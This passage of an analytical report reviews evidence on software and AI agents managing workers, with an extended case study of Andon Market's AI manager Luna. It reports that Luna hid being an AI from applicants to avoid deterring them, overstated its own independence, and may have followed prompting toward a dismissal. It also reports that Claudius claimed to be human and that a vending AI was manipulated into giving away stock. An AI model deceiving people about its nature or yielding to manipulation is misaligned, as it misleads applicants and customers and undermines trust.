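Equal workloads could have helped by making the process seem fairer, as automatic assignment did at Alibaba's warehouse, or hurt if leaders had been giving more cases to faster analysts. Teams whose leaders distributed cases more unequally finished about 17 percentage points more of them on time, but this inequality was not randomised. The algorithm's effect was about the same in teams with equal and unequal workloads, so there is no good evidence that equalising workloads caused the loss.

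The missing data are a more likely cause. A rule that sent more complex cases to analysts with more legal experience would have needed one extra column in the agency's spreadsheet. If Ferreira and Cermeño León are right about matching, such a rule might have recovered much of the loss without human judgement. Nobody has tested it, and it would recover less if the leaders were mainly using knowledge that isn't on a CV.

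The experiment may also overstate the leaders' advantage over the algorithm. They assigned work to only 39 analysts instead of 95, so they could think longer about each one. Leaders with more analysts would have less time for each, and their advantage would probably shrink.

### Tax audits and property values in Senegal

A larger experiment in Senegal also found that officials did better than a simple algorithm. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compared tax audits that inspectors chose with audits that a risk score chose, each half of the annual programme. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which detected 47% less evasion and didn't reduce corruption.

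The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Another 2025 version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. An early version, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022), found no clear difference in the payments that inspectors demanded. Inspectors could put less effort into audits they hadn't chosen, so some of the shortfall may be due to their reluctance rather than the algorithm's choices.

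As in Peru, the algorithm had little information to use. Its formula looked for firms whose tax returns were unusual or conflicted with other records. The early version was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with outside information, such as customs data, and less likely at other firms. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

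Officials don't always have an information advantage. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied a property tax census in Dakar, Senegal, where officials had always estimated the values of homes by judgement. The researchers helped build an algorithm calibrated on 4,916 valuations by professional assessors. It reduced the average gap between a property's value on the tax roll and its market value by 45% when it used officials' descriptions of the property, and by 56% when it used only data collected remotely. Most of the officials' errors came from not knowing the market, while the algorithm had learned from assessors who knew it. Officials had an advantage only for some of the cheapest properties, where meeting the owner or learning the rent helped them.

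### What an AI agent could learn from the files

An AI agent could read each case file and estimate how long that case would take, instead of relying on an average for its sector and complexity. It could also learn some of what a good team leader knows about the analysts. It could check past cases to see which subjects they have handled and whether they met their deadlines, and compare successive drafts to see how much their reviewers had to correct.

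This only works if the agency keeps those records, and the researchers didn't measure corrections, which suggests it may not. New staff have few records of any kind, although an agent could read their CVs. Leaders also know things that nobody writes down, such as which analyst is about to resign or works badly with a particular reviewer. An agent could ask the analysts and leaders about these things, but they might not tell it everything.

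The agent would also have to separate analysts' skill from the difficulty of their cases, as a warehouse has to do with pickers and their lists. The algorithm's random split helps, because it shows how analysts did on cases nobody had chosen to suit them. But each analyst had only about 15 cases. For someone whose true completion rate is 38%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

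The agency could begin with an inexpensive test, giving the agent only the information available in August 2023 and asking it to predict which of the algorithm's 833 cases analysts would finish by December. If its predictions were no better than those of a formula using complexity, sector and experience, reading the files would have added little.

Even if the agent predicts well, showing that it assigns work well would take a new field experiment. One group of analysts would get cases from their leaders, another from a simple rule that takes account of experience, and a third from the agent. Without the simple rule, researchers might credit the agent for information that was already in the spreadsheet. A fourth group could test the arrangement that Innovations for Poverty Action recommends, in which software proposes a distribution of cases and leaders adjust it. The leaders' changes might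 not help, since managers who often overrode a job test made worse hires.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the first. With 95 analysts, the standard error on the algorithm's effect was 2.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires a standard error of about 1.8, which means around 200 analysts for each pair of methods compared. A smaller agency could instead run the trial over several rounds of cases, which would also show whether the agent improves as it receives more of each analyst's work.

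## Andon Market, where an AI agent manages shop staff

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna has done most of a manager's job since the shop opened in April 2026, whereas the algorithm at Peru's environmental agency took over one part of a team leader's job. Luna hired the staff and set their pay and hours. That summer, it recommended dismissing one of them for lateness, but only after people at Andon Labs, the AI research company that owns the shop, told it to look up its own attendance rules.

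### The shop and its manager

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and told the agent to open a shop, spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). The company's co-founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said they didn't expect the shop to make much money. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, so a year's rent would use up most of the budget.

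The company first built Luna on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* lists its tools as a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. Luna designed the brand, set the prices and chose the stock of books, candles, prints and games. Customers talk to it through a corded telephone, and staff do all the physical work.

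Thirteen days after the opening, the shop published *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by its AI agent, Luna. According to the post, Luna approved stock orders and changed staff schedules without asking anyone, and turned to a human "Board" when a tool broke or a strategic question came up. On whether it could dismiss staff, Luna wrote "technically yes". The post is weak evidence of how much people helped, because it is the agent's own account of its independence and replies to sceptics.

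Luna has less authority over employment than the post suggests. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026). Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna therefore manages rotas and days off, but cannot dismiss anyone unless the company acts.

### Project Vend

Andon Labs and Anthropic had already tested an AI shopkeeper. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to The Next Web, in the first phase Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

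For the second phase, the companies gave the agent a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and a way to send payment links. The project also expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. Sales rose and weekly losses became rare, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

The model and the tools changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them raised revenue. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent can look up a cost or a stock level before agreeing to a price, but it can't look up whether a customer is lying. A vending machine that Andon Labs set up for The Wall Street Journal had a similar weakness. Reporters manipulated its AI into giving away the whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Employees can also try to talk a manager into things,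 such as extra days off.

### Hiring staff and running the rota

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in the advert would "likely deter good applicants". Disclosure may deter few people, since few applicants at PSG in the Philippines refused to talk to an AI that identified itself. However, PSG's applicants were only agreeing to an interview, while Luna's would also be working for the AI, so Luna's applicants have a stronger reason to refuse and a stronger claim to be told.

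Success reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man, or about $4,000 a year for a full-time worker. The shop had so few employees that the gap might reflect experience or other individual differences, but an ordinary employer would have to be able to explain it.

SFist reported that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule staff. The Next Web reported instead that Luna lost the rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

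Luna was also a lenient manager. It and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for leave, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. The Hustle reports that Luna granted days off even when this forced the shop to close, and that it offered to lend an employee money. Luna also approved seven consecutive days of shifts, which may have broken California labour law. Ordinary scheduling software could block such a rota with a simple rule.

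Luna also made the staff handbook stricter after camera footage showed an employee checking a phone during a slow hour. Apparently, it could write rules much more easily than it could apply them to a particular person.

The staff also had little power to act without Luna. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash, cards or app payments because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. When a human manager is off sick, someone else can normally take payments.

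### How the dismissal happened

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026. It probably happened in July, since LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), published the next day, dates it to the previous month.

Luna had written the handbook six days before hiring the employee. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Since only six shifts began on time, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three late arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, Luna should have sent the warning by then.

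Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. In one of the 17 cases, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed also reports that the employee bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Accounts differ on how Luna responded before the company stepped in. The Next Web reports months of escalating warnings and extra training, but no action on the employee's contract. LobsterBlog says that Luna replied "no worries" to all of the staff's 27 late arrivals. TechFeed counts 27 late arrivals across the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café combined, and says that neither agent issued a warning. The count may come from a period before the warnings, in which case both versions could be true.

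The table shows what Luna and the people at Andon Labs each did.

| Stage | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Wrote the handbook | |
| Enforcing it | Recorded 6 of 17 late arrivals | |
| Opening the case | | Told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit |
| First proposal | Suggested only a warning | Pointed out that the employee had already received warnings |
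| Second proposal | Recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative | Reviewed the recommendation |
| Telling the employee | Advised doing it in conversation | Carried out the dismissal |

Luna didn't have the authority to dismiss anyone, because its recommendation had no effect unless the company acted on it. On Alex Wood's scale, this was software assisting a human manager. The company disclosed that this was a single event and that it had to remind Luna to act.

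Luna's recommendation is also hard to separate from what the company seemed to want. Asking whether an employee "is really the right fit" hints that the answer is no. When Luna suggested a warning, a person gave a reason why a warning wasn't enough, and Luna then recommended dismissal. That reason was relevant and may have changed the recommendation on its merits. But language models also tend to agree with the people instructing them, and the exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

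The process was also poor for the employee, since someone whose manager replies "no worries" could reasonably conclude that the lateness was excused. A firm that lets an agent manage people informally by message for months, and then applies a written policy to those months, will have trouble showing that it treated its staff fairly.

### Memory, initiative and judgement

Luna's failure to act on the lateness had at least three causes, and some are easier to fix than others.

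The first was memory. A language model works only from the text in front of it, and an agent that runs for months produces far more than it can take in at once, so it saves notes and has to look them up when they matter. Luna still had its handbook and found the rules when the company told it to search, but nothing had prompted it to look when the employee was late. Software that counts late clock-ins and issues a warning at the third would have caught the problem weeks earlier, much as Amazon's system writes up slow workers automatically. A firm could give an agent such a counter as a tool, and Project Vend suggests that tools of this kind help.

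Luna also lacked initiative. It replied when an employee sent a message, but nothing prompted it to review that employee's whole record. The Next Web concludes that every consequential decision followed a human prompt. That seems true of discipline, but it is an overstatement if stock orders and prices count as consequential. Scheduling a weekly review of each employee might solve much of the problem and would take little effort, though the agent would still have to raise awkward subjects unprompted.

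Judgement is harder to fix because it can fail even when the agent has the facts. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs tested this by replaying the dismissal three times on each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models tended to recommend it more consistently. In a later test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for agreeing with users too readily, recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs.

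With only three runs per model, a model that would recommend dismissal half the time has a one in eight chance of doing so all three times. The replays also used a case in which dismissal was easy to defend, so a model that always recommended dismissal would have got a perfect result. A proper test of judgement would also include employees who were late because of a sick child or a cancelled bus, and check that the model recommended keeping them.

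Petersson has warned that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could be bad for the people those models manage. The replays don't show this. He also thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier, though nobody tested this by giving the same record to a group of human managers. If he is right, the firmer models were closer to normal practice.

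Luna failed more clearly when hiring a replacement. It recommended hiring an applicant despite several worrying signs, as did the seven models in all 21 replays. They treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. When the company reminded them how the previous employee had behaved, they decided in 18 of the 21 replays to check references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of the 21 replays.

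The company finally required at least one reference and, when none came through, didn't hire the applicant. Luna's decision was neither illegal nor unethical, so the company intervened beyond the limits Petersson described. Lost notes can't explain the agents' leniency here, because they knew nobody had confirmed the applicant's record.

### An AI manager working with a human one

At Andon Market, the agent did better when a person prompted it. A small workplace trial, which the BBC reported in 2024, tested whether an AI manager and a human manager also do better together at simple tasks. The AI, the human or both prompted staff to plan their working day and to log in on time. The AI and the human each succeeded a little under half the time on their own. Together they got staff to plan their days roughly 70% of the time, but they hardly improved punctuality.

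The gain in planning may have come from more prompting, since staff with two managers were probably reminded by both. The trial had no group with two human managers, so it can't show whether the AI contributed anything special. It was also too small to support strong conclusions about other workplaces. Still, its result for punctuality is a reason for caution about Luna, because it suggests that reminders alone may not have made the employee arrive on time, whoever sent them.

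### Money

The shop hasn't made a profit. By mid-August its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog. The Hustle reported that the shop was "down $62k", but it probably mistook the remaining balance for the loss.

Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business sense, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. But lateness can't have cost much. Even if the employee had been 68 minutes late on all 17 occasions, the shop would have lost about 19 hours of work, worth under $400 at $20 an hour. Five months' rent, by contrast, comes to $37,500, nearly the whole fall in the balance.

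If the shop paid the rent from that balance, its sales must have covered almost everything else, including stock and wages. This seems unlikely, because two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost almost $7,000 a month. Andon Labs may be paying some costs separately, so the true loss may be larger.

Luna also made many poor purchases. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them up for sale. It reordered products that weren't selling and spent $700 on prints of its own art. The café in Stockholm also struggled under Mona. By mid-May it had spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 and made about $5,700 in sales. New shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too, so these results don't show that an AI manager is worse than an inexperienced human one.

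In September, Slashdot relayed an SFGate report that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. The latest figure is $26,247.21, which appears on an unlabelled button in a photograph of the shop's tablet published with KQED's podcast episode *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, released on 2 December 2026. If this is the remaining balance, the shop has lost about another $35,000 since mid-August, or roughly $10,000 a month, and will run out of money in less than three months at that rate. If it is total sales since April, the shop has taken in about $3,300 a month, less than half its rent.

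### What the employees said

The remaining staff have described the job very differently. One part-time employee, who had worked there since the opening, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he described his former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna wasn't making money.

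Ynetnews, retelling Perrigo's report in TIME, says instead that employees found reporting to an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". These accounts may come from different people or describe different things, since someone can find a job easy and still dislike the idea of an AI boss. Andon Market has had only about three employees at a time, so two people could easily be most of the staff.

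These accounts are also a poor guide to what an ordinary employer should expect, because Andon Market's staff have guaranteed pay that doesn't depend on the shop's profits, and they can appeal to people who are watching the agent closely. Workers whose income depended on Luna's decisions might have been less tolerant of its mistakes.

### One shop, three models and a firm that wants attention

Andon Labs gains from publicity. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the company. In September the company announced that it was opening up its platform, so it may also gain commercially from interest in AI managers. It therefore has a reason to announce the first dismissal by an AI and to choose which parts of the story to publish. But it also published many details that make its agent look incompetent,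 including the forgotten handbook and its own prompts, which makes the account more believable.

No other shop can serve as a control group, and the agent's underlying model has changed. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model in its account of the dismissal, but The Star and TechFeed both name Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. Andon Labs most likely upgraded Luna after the opening. KQED's photograph shows that Luna had moved to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, by December. The rota mistakes therefore probably came from one model and the dismissal from another, and neither model runs the shop now.

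Andon Labs could learn more about newer models by replaying the employee's record from the first shift instead of from the moment a person intervened. Each model would receive the messages, clock-in times and camera footage in the order Luna received them, with no reminder about the handbook. This would show on which shift each model first issued a warning, and whether it proposed dismissal before anyone asked. Andon Market has no comparison with human managers, so the company could also give the same material to experienced shop managers.

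## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Andon Market is the only case in which one system took on almost all of a manager's functions, and the only one without a comparator. The other systems did smaller parts of the job, so their results are easier to compare with one another. The table gives each case's main result, the date of the evidence and the kind of system.

| Case and system | Function | Comparator | Design | Effect on output | Effect on turnover | Effect on errors | Final authority |
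|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pickers, 2019; fixed rule | Assigning work | A person using the same rule | Field experiment, 50 workers | Up about 16% | Not measured | Not measured | Software |
| Amazon warehouses, 2019–2023; fixed rules | Setting pace, monitoring, disciplining | Amazon itself during the 2020 pause in discipline | Before and after | No public estimate | About 150% a year, no comparison | Injuries 40% lower after the pause began, cause disputed | Software for speed warnings, managers for idle time |
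| Debt collectors, published 2021; AI feedback | Coaching | Human reviewers | Field experiment, 265 workers | Up 7% when staff knew about the AI | Nobody left within the month | Collectors corrected more mistakes | Managers |
| Customer-support chats, 2020–2021; language model | Coaching | Ordinary supervision | Staggered rollout, 5,172 workers | Up 15% | Down about 10 points among newer staff | Little change in quality | Workers |
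| Call-centre interviews, 2025; AI agent | Hiring | Human recruiters | Field experiment, 67,056 applications | 17% more applicants in the job after a month | No change among those hired | Not measured | Recruiters |
| Job test at 15 firms, published 2018; prediction model | Hiring | Managers using CVs and interviews | Staggered rollout | Little or none | Hires stayed longer | Not measured | Managers |
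| UberX, 2015; dispatch and pricing software | Assigning work, setting pay | Taxi drivers, many with no supervisor | Comparison of fleets | Share of time or miles with a passenger 38% higher | Not measured | Fewer detours on some airport trips (2016) | Software, but drivers could decline trips |
| Uber in Britain, 2023; pricing algorithm | Setting pay | Uber's earlier formula | Before and after, 258 drivers | Not measured; drivers' hourly pay down 14% | Not measured | Not measured | Software, but drivers could decline trips |
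| Peru's environmental agency, 2023; optimisation rule | Assigning work | Team leaders | Field experiment, 95 analysts | Cases finished on time down 5 points, could be chance | Not measured | No clear change in appeals | Software |
| Andon Market, 2026; AI agent | Almost all | None | Single shop | Shop losing money | One dismissal | Rota mistakes, unrecorded lateness | Agent for rotas and stock, company for dismissal |

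Researchers know much more about output than about turnover. Only the support-chat study and the two hiring studies could detect a change in how many people left. Errors are even harder to compare, because they are injuries in one row, detours in another and successful appeals in a third.

Where software made the final decision, it mostly assigned tasks to workers or set the pay for trips. None of the studies with a comparator tested software that hired or dismissed people on its own.

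### Work that is easy to measure

One possible explanation is that software manages well when a firm can count what workers produce. Most of the gains fit this explanation, since items picked, money collected and chats resolved all appear in a database soon after the work is done. Andon Market did badly, and much of a shop assistant's work is hard to count.

The Peruvian agency doesn't fit the pattern, because it could count finished cases as easily as a warehouse counts picked items. But it couldn't predict how long a given case would take a given analyst. The AI interviews are also an awkward fit. Nobody has a good measure of how well a job interview went, yet the AI did at least as well as the recruiters. The researchers could, however, measure the result by counting how many hires were still in the job a month later.

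The evidence is also biased toward this explanation, because researchers can only find gains in work that someone measures. If software made shop assistants kinder to customers, none of these studies would have shown it.

Software is more likely to raise output that is easy to count, but that doesn't make the system safe. Amazon times almost every movement its pickers make, yet its scanners don't record possible harm to their backs and shoulders. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* mentions a 2020 study with a similar result. Truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish in time.

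### What managers know

Peru's team leaders and Senegal's tax inspectors did better than algorithms that had little information. Ferreira and Cermeño León also cite an Indian experiment, which compared random environmental inspections with ones that officials chose, as further evidence that removing officials' judgement can lower performance. They note that removing it can raise performance where discretion mainly allows favouritism or theft.

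The job test is evidence against this explanation, because managers with more overrides made worse hires. But these managers had met the applicants only briefly, while Peru's team leaders had worked with the people they judged, and soft information is probably worth more when it comes from working with someone.

The Alibaba experiment can't count for or against this explanation, because the distributor had no say in who got which list.

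Even the advantage of Peru's team leaders may have come from data in the personnel files. So a more accurate explanation may be that software does worse when it lacks information that managers use, soft or not. This version accounts for differences in output better than the other three explanations, although the Peruvian estimate is imprecise and Senegal's inspectors may have neglected audits they hadn't chosen.

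Giving people an algorithm's prediction to supply missing information, and letting them decide what to do with it, doesn't always work as planned. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) report a field experiment in public employment agencies that gave caseworkers predictions of how long each job seeker would be unemployed. The aim was to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way the predictions were meant to encourage.

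### Whether workers think the system is fair

The experiments with Alibaba's pickers and the debt collectors both kept the decisions identical and varied whether they were presented as coming from a machine or a person. Workers' beliefs about the source affected output in both experiments, but in opposite directions. Believing that a machine was responsible raised output by about 16% among the pickers and lowered it by about 5% among the collectors.

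Other research is just as divided. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. It found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, although this depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. But *The power of precision*, by Deng, Lu and colleagues, found that algorithmic monitoring and evaluation of employees in conventional jobs could make their organisation seem fairer.

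*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* cites research showing that people value a machine's impartiality most when they expect a human manager to be biased. This may help to reconcile these findings, because the pickers probably had more reason to expect bias than the debt collectors did.

Whether fairness affects how much people produce is less clear. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an online field experiment in which workers under an AI manager did not differ significantly from those under a human one in performance, motivation or sense of fairness. In five other studies, some with a live manager built on GPT-3, participants under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions.

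Fairness is probably a better guide to how workers feel than to how much they produce. Peru's algorithm equalised workloads, which should have seemed fair, but output did not rise. The debt collectors distrusted the AI's feedback and still brought in more money with it. In *Analyzing the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Managerial Algorithms*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers and found that those who thought the software matched and evaluated drivers more fairly were more satisfied with the job. The survey can't show which came first, since a driver who likes the job may judge the software more generously.

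### Information or punishment

The AI feedback, the suggested replies and the demand forecasts for taxi drivers in Yokohama all gave workers useful information without punishing them, and improved performance. The evidence of harm is most serious for Amazon's system, which punishes slow workers. Several results don't fit this pattern.

Uber drivers drove better after warnings that they could lose access to the app. Taxi drivers took fewer detours after moving to Uber, where passengers could rate them and complain. Threats can evidently change behaviour that a firm can observe. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a survey of 223 employees in China, found that monitoring to develop staff and monitoring to prevent misconduct were both associated with better performance.

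None of the cases tested the same system with and without penalties on comparable workers. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork, described in Scientific American. Top performers became nearly 20% less productive when they were allowed to switch off monitoring software but weren't told why. Their productivity didn't fall when they were told they had earned this freedom through good work. The effect of the change thus depended on what workers could infer from it about their standing with the client.

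### What monitoring does on average

Researchers have studied monitoring more than any other managerial function, so their findings can help check whether the cases are typical. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

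| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

If a firm monitors half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 means the monitored half is on average about 0.22 standard deviations more stressed, so the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored workers. Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting the firm's resources and deliberately working slowly. Monitoring and this behaviour may each increase the other, because firms with more misconduct have more reason to monitor.

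Ravid's 2022 meta-analysis of more than 23,000 people also found no correlation between monitoring and performance. A smaller conference version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), had found a small positive correlation of 0.11 with task performance, which the larger version did not confirm. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024) also concludes that the overall effect on performance is neutral, with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. König suggests the effects may be small because opposing ones cancel out.

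Individual systems can affect performance even if the average effect is zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the correlations are normally distributed, about one system in six has a correlation with performance above 0.09. At the British warehouse where lasting differences between workers had a standard deviation of 22%, a correlation that high would mean a gain of roughly 4% or more. Alibaba's 16% gain would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33, far outside the usual range.

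The cases with large gains are therefore not typical of monitoring, probably because their software did more than monitor workers. Siegel and colleagues could classify the system in 27 performance samples, and in 21 of those the system gave workers no feedback.

The meta-analyses only weakly support the idea that information works better than punishment. In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring reduced job satisfaction more when it came with performance targets (−0.25 against −0.08), but only two samples had targets. Ravid and colleagues' 2020 version found that monitoring for appraisal was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20) and monitoring for development with better ones (0.20). The development figure came from three studies, and its true value could be zero.

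One result seems to contradict the idea. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. Monitoring was more stressful in workplaces anyway, probably because people's pay and jobs were at stake, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

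These averages come from studies of much simpler systems than today's. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The averages are still useful evidence that recording what people do is rarely enough to improve their work.

### Which results become public

Firms decide which systems researchers may study, and they are more likely to choose ones they expect to work. They can also end a disappointing trial or refuse to share its data. The clearest gains in the table all come from companies that cooperated with researchers or supplied data. For example, one of the researchers on the Alibaba experiment worked for Alibaba.

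The least flattering evidence about companies came from drivers who used data protection law to get their records from Uber, and from Amazon injury studies that became public through testimony and a Senate investigation. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that Amazon's leaders changed the focus of one of those studies, Project Soteria, while it was under way. Public agencies in Peru and Senegal allowed trials whose results went against their algorithms, but another study in Senegal, on property valuation, favoured the algorithm. Who controlled the data thus predicts the direction of a result about as well as any of the four explanations.

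Selective publication can make a useless system look effective. Suppose ten warehouses each test such a system on 50 pickers, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, as at Alibaba. By chance, the best of the ten results would show a gain of about 9% on average. If only that warehouse published, the system would look promising. Alibaba's second experiment makes this an unlikely explanation for its result, but most of the other cases have no replication.

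The researchers registered their plans in advance for the Peruvian trial and the AI interviews. This makes it harder to report only the favourable outcomes, but it can't reveal trials that firms never allowed. Siegel and colleagues found no strong sign of publication bias, but their tests detect small studies with suspiciously large effects, so the tests would also miss research that never took place.

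The critics' evidence is selected too, since it relies partly on workers who came forward. Still, a firm that buys a system like one of the successful ones should expect a smaller gain than the published figure.

### When higher output doesn't pay

A firm can also lose money on a system that raises output. In an invented example, a warehouse employs 100 pickers at £30,000 a year each, and 60% of them leave every year. New software raises output by 8%, which would otherwise cost £2,400 per worker in extra wages. The software costs £400 per worker, which leaves a gain of £2,000.

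Suppose that replacing a picker costs £5,000, including recruitment, training and slow first weeks. The firm can then afford 0.4 extra leavers per job, so it breaks even when turnover reaches 100%. If the faster pace also causes four more injuries a year per 100 workers, at a cost to the firm of £10,000 each, the gain falls to £1,600 per worker and the break-even point to 92%. In general:

Extra turnover at break-even = (output gain × annual pay − software cost per worker − extra injuries per worker × cost of an injury) ÷ cost of replacing a worker

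The result depends heavily on the size of the output gain and the cost of replacing a worker.

| Output gain | Cost of replacing a worker | Extra injuries per 100 workers | Break-even turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | £5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 8% | £5,000 | 4 | 92% |
| 8% | £15,000 | 4 | 71% |
| 3% | £5,000 | 4 | 62% |

A true gain of 3% is at the bottom of the plausible range for the Alibaba experiment, and two extra leavers a year would cancel a gain that small. Where training takes longer and replacing a worker costs £15,000, an 11 percentage point rise in turnover would cancel even an 8% gain.

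Injuries look less important in this calculation because the firm pays only part of their cost. If each injury cost the firm £10,000, 20 extra injuries a year would cancel the 8% gain if turnover did not change. If the full cost, including the worker's lost income and pain, were £50,000, four would cancel it. The firm would still record a profit after those four injuries, while its workers and the public would bear most of the loss.

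Among the cases, only the support-chat study has reasonably good data on both output and turnover, and both improved there.

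## How soon AI agents could gain managerial authority, and in which roles

Firms have bought software that manages people despite uncertain returns, but few let it make the decisions that can harm workers most. By the end of 2029, AI agents will probably assign tasks, coach call-centre staff and turn down job applicants at many large American employers. They are unlikely to dismiss employees on their own authority before the 2030s, partly for legal reasons.

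### Who uses the software now

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool, from ones that allocate schedules to ones that sanction poor performance. The table shows the share whose firms used at least one tool of each type.

| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
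|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

More than three quarters of the American managers reported having at least ten of the 15 tools. Firms are more cautious about using tools to punish workers than to reward them. According to the OECD, 23% of managers across the six countries had tools that reward good performance, and 14% had tools that penalize poor performance.

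Other surveys, several of which are compared by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), give very different totals. A 2024 survey of workers found that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers across the EU, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. A survey of firms in the same year found that 14.5% used it. Both figures could be right. If one firm with 1,000 workers uses the software and 99 firms with ten workers each don't, it covers about half of the workforce but only 1% of firms. The surveys also differ in their definitions and in how they word their questions.

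These figures don't separate software that advises a manager from software that decides, although EPRS judges that most current systems only assist managers. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when the manager does nothing. A program only advises if the manager has to publish the rota it drafts, but it decides if the rota goes out at noon on Friday unless the manager stops it. A manager answering the OECD's questions could report either program as a tool that allocates schedules. The 90% is therefore an upper limit on the share of American firms that have given software managerial authority, and the true share is probably far lower.

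Some firms already give AI agents a formal place in the organisation. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and found that 23% worked at organisations that list AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The share among all employers is probably lower, because the managers came from a research firm's panel and organisations with listed agents were more often large or in technology or finance.

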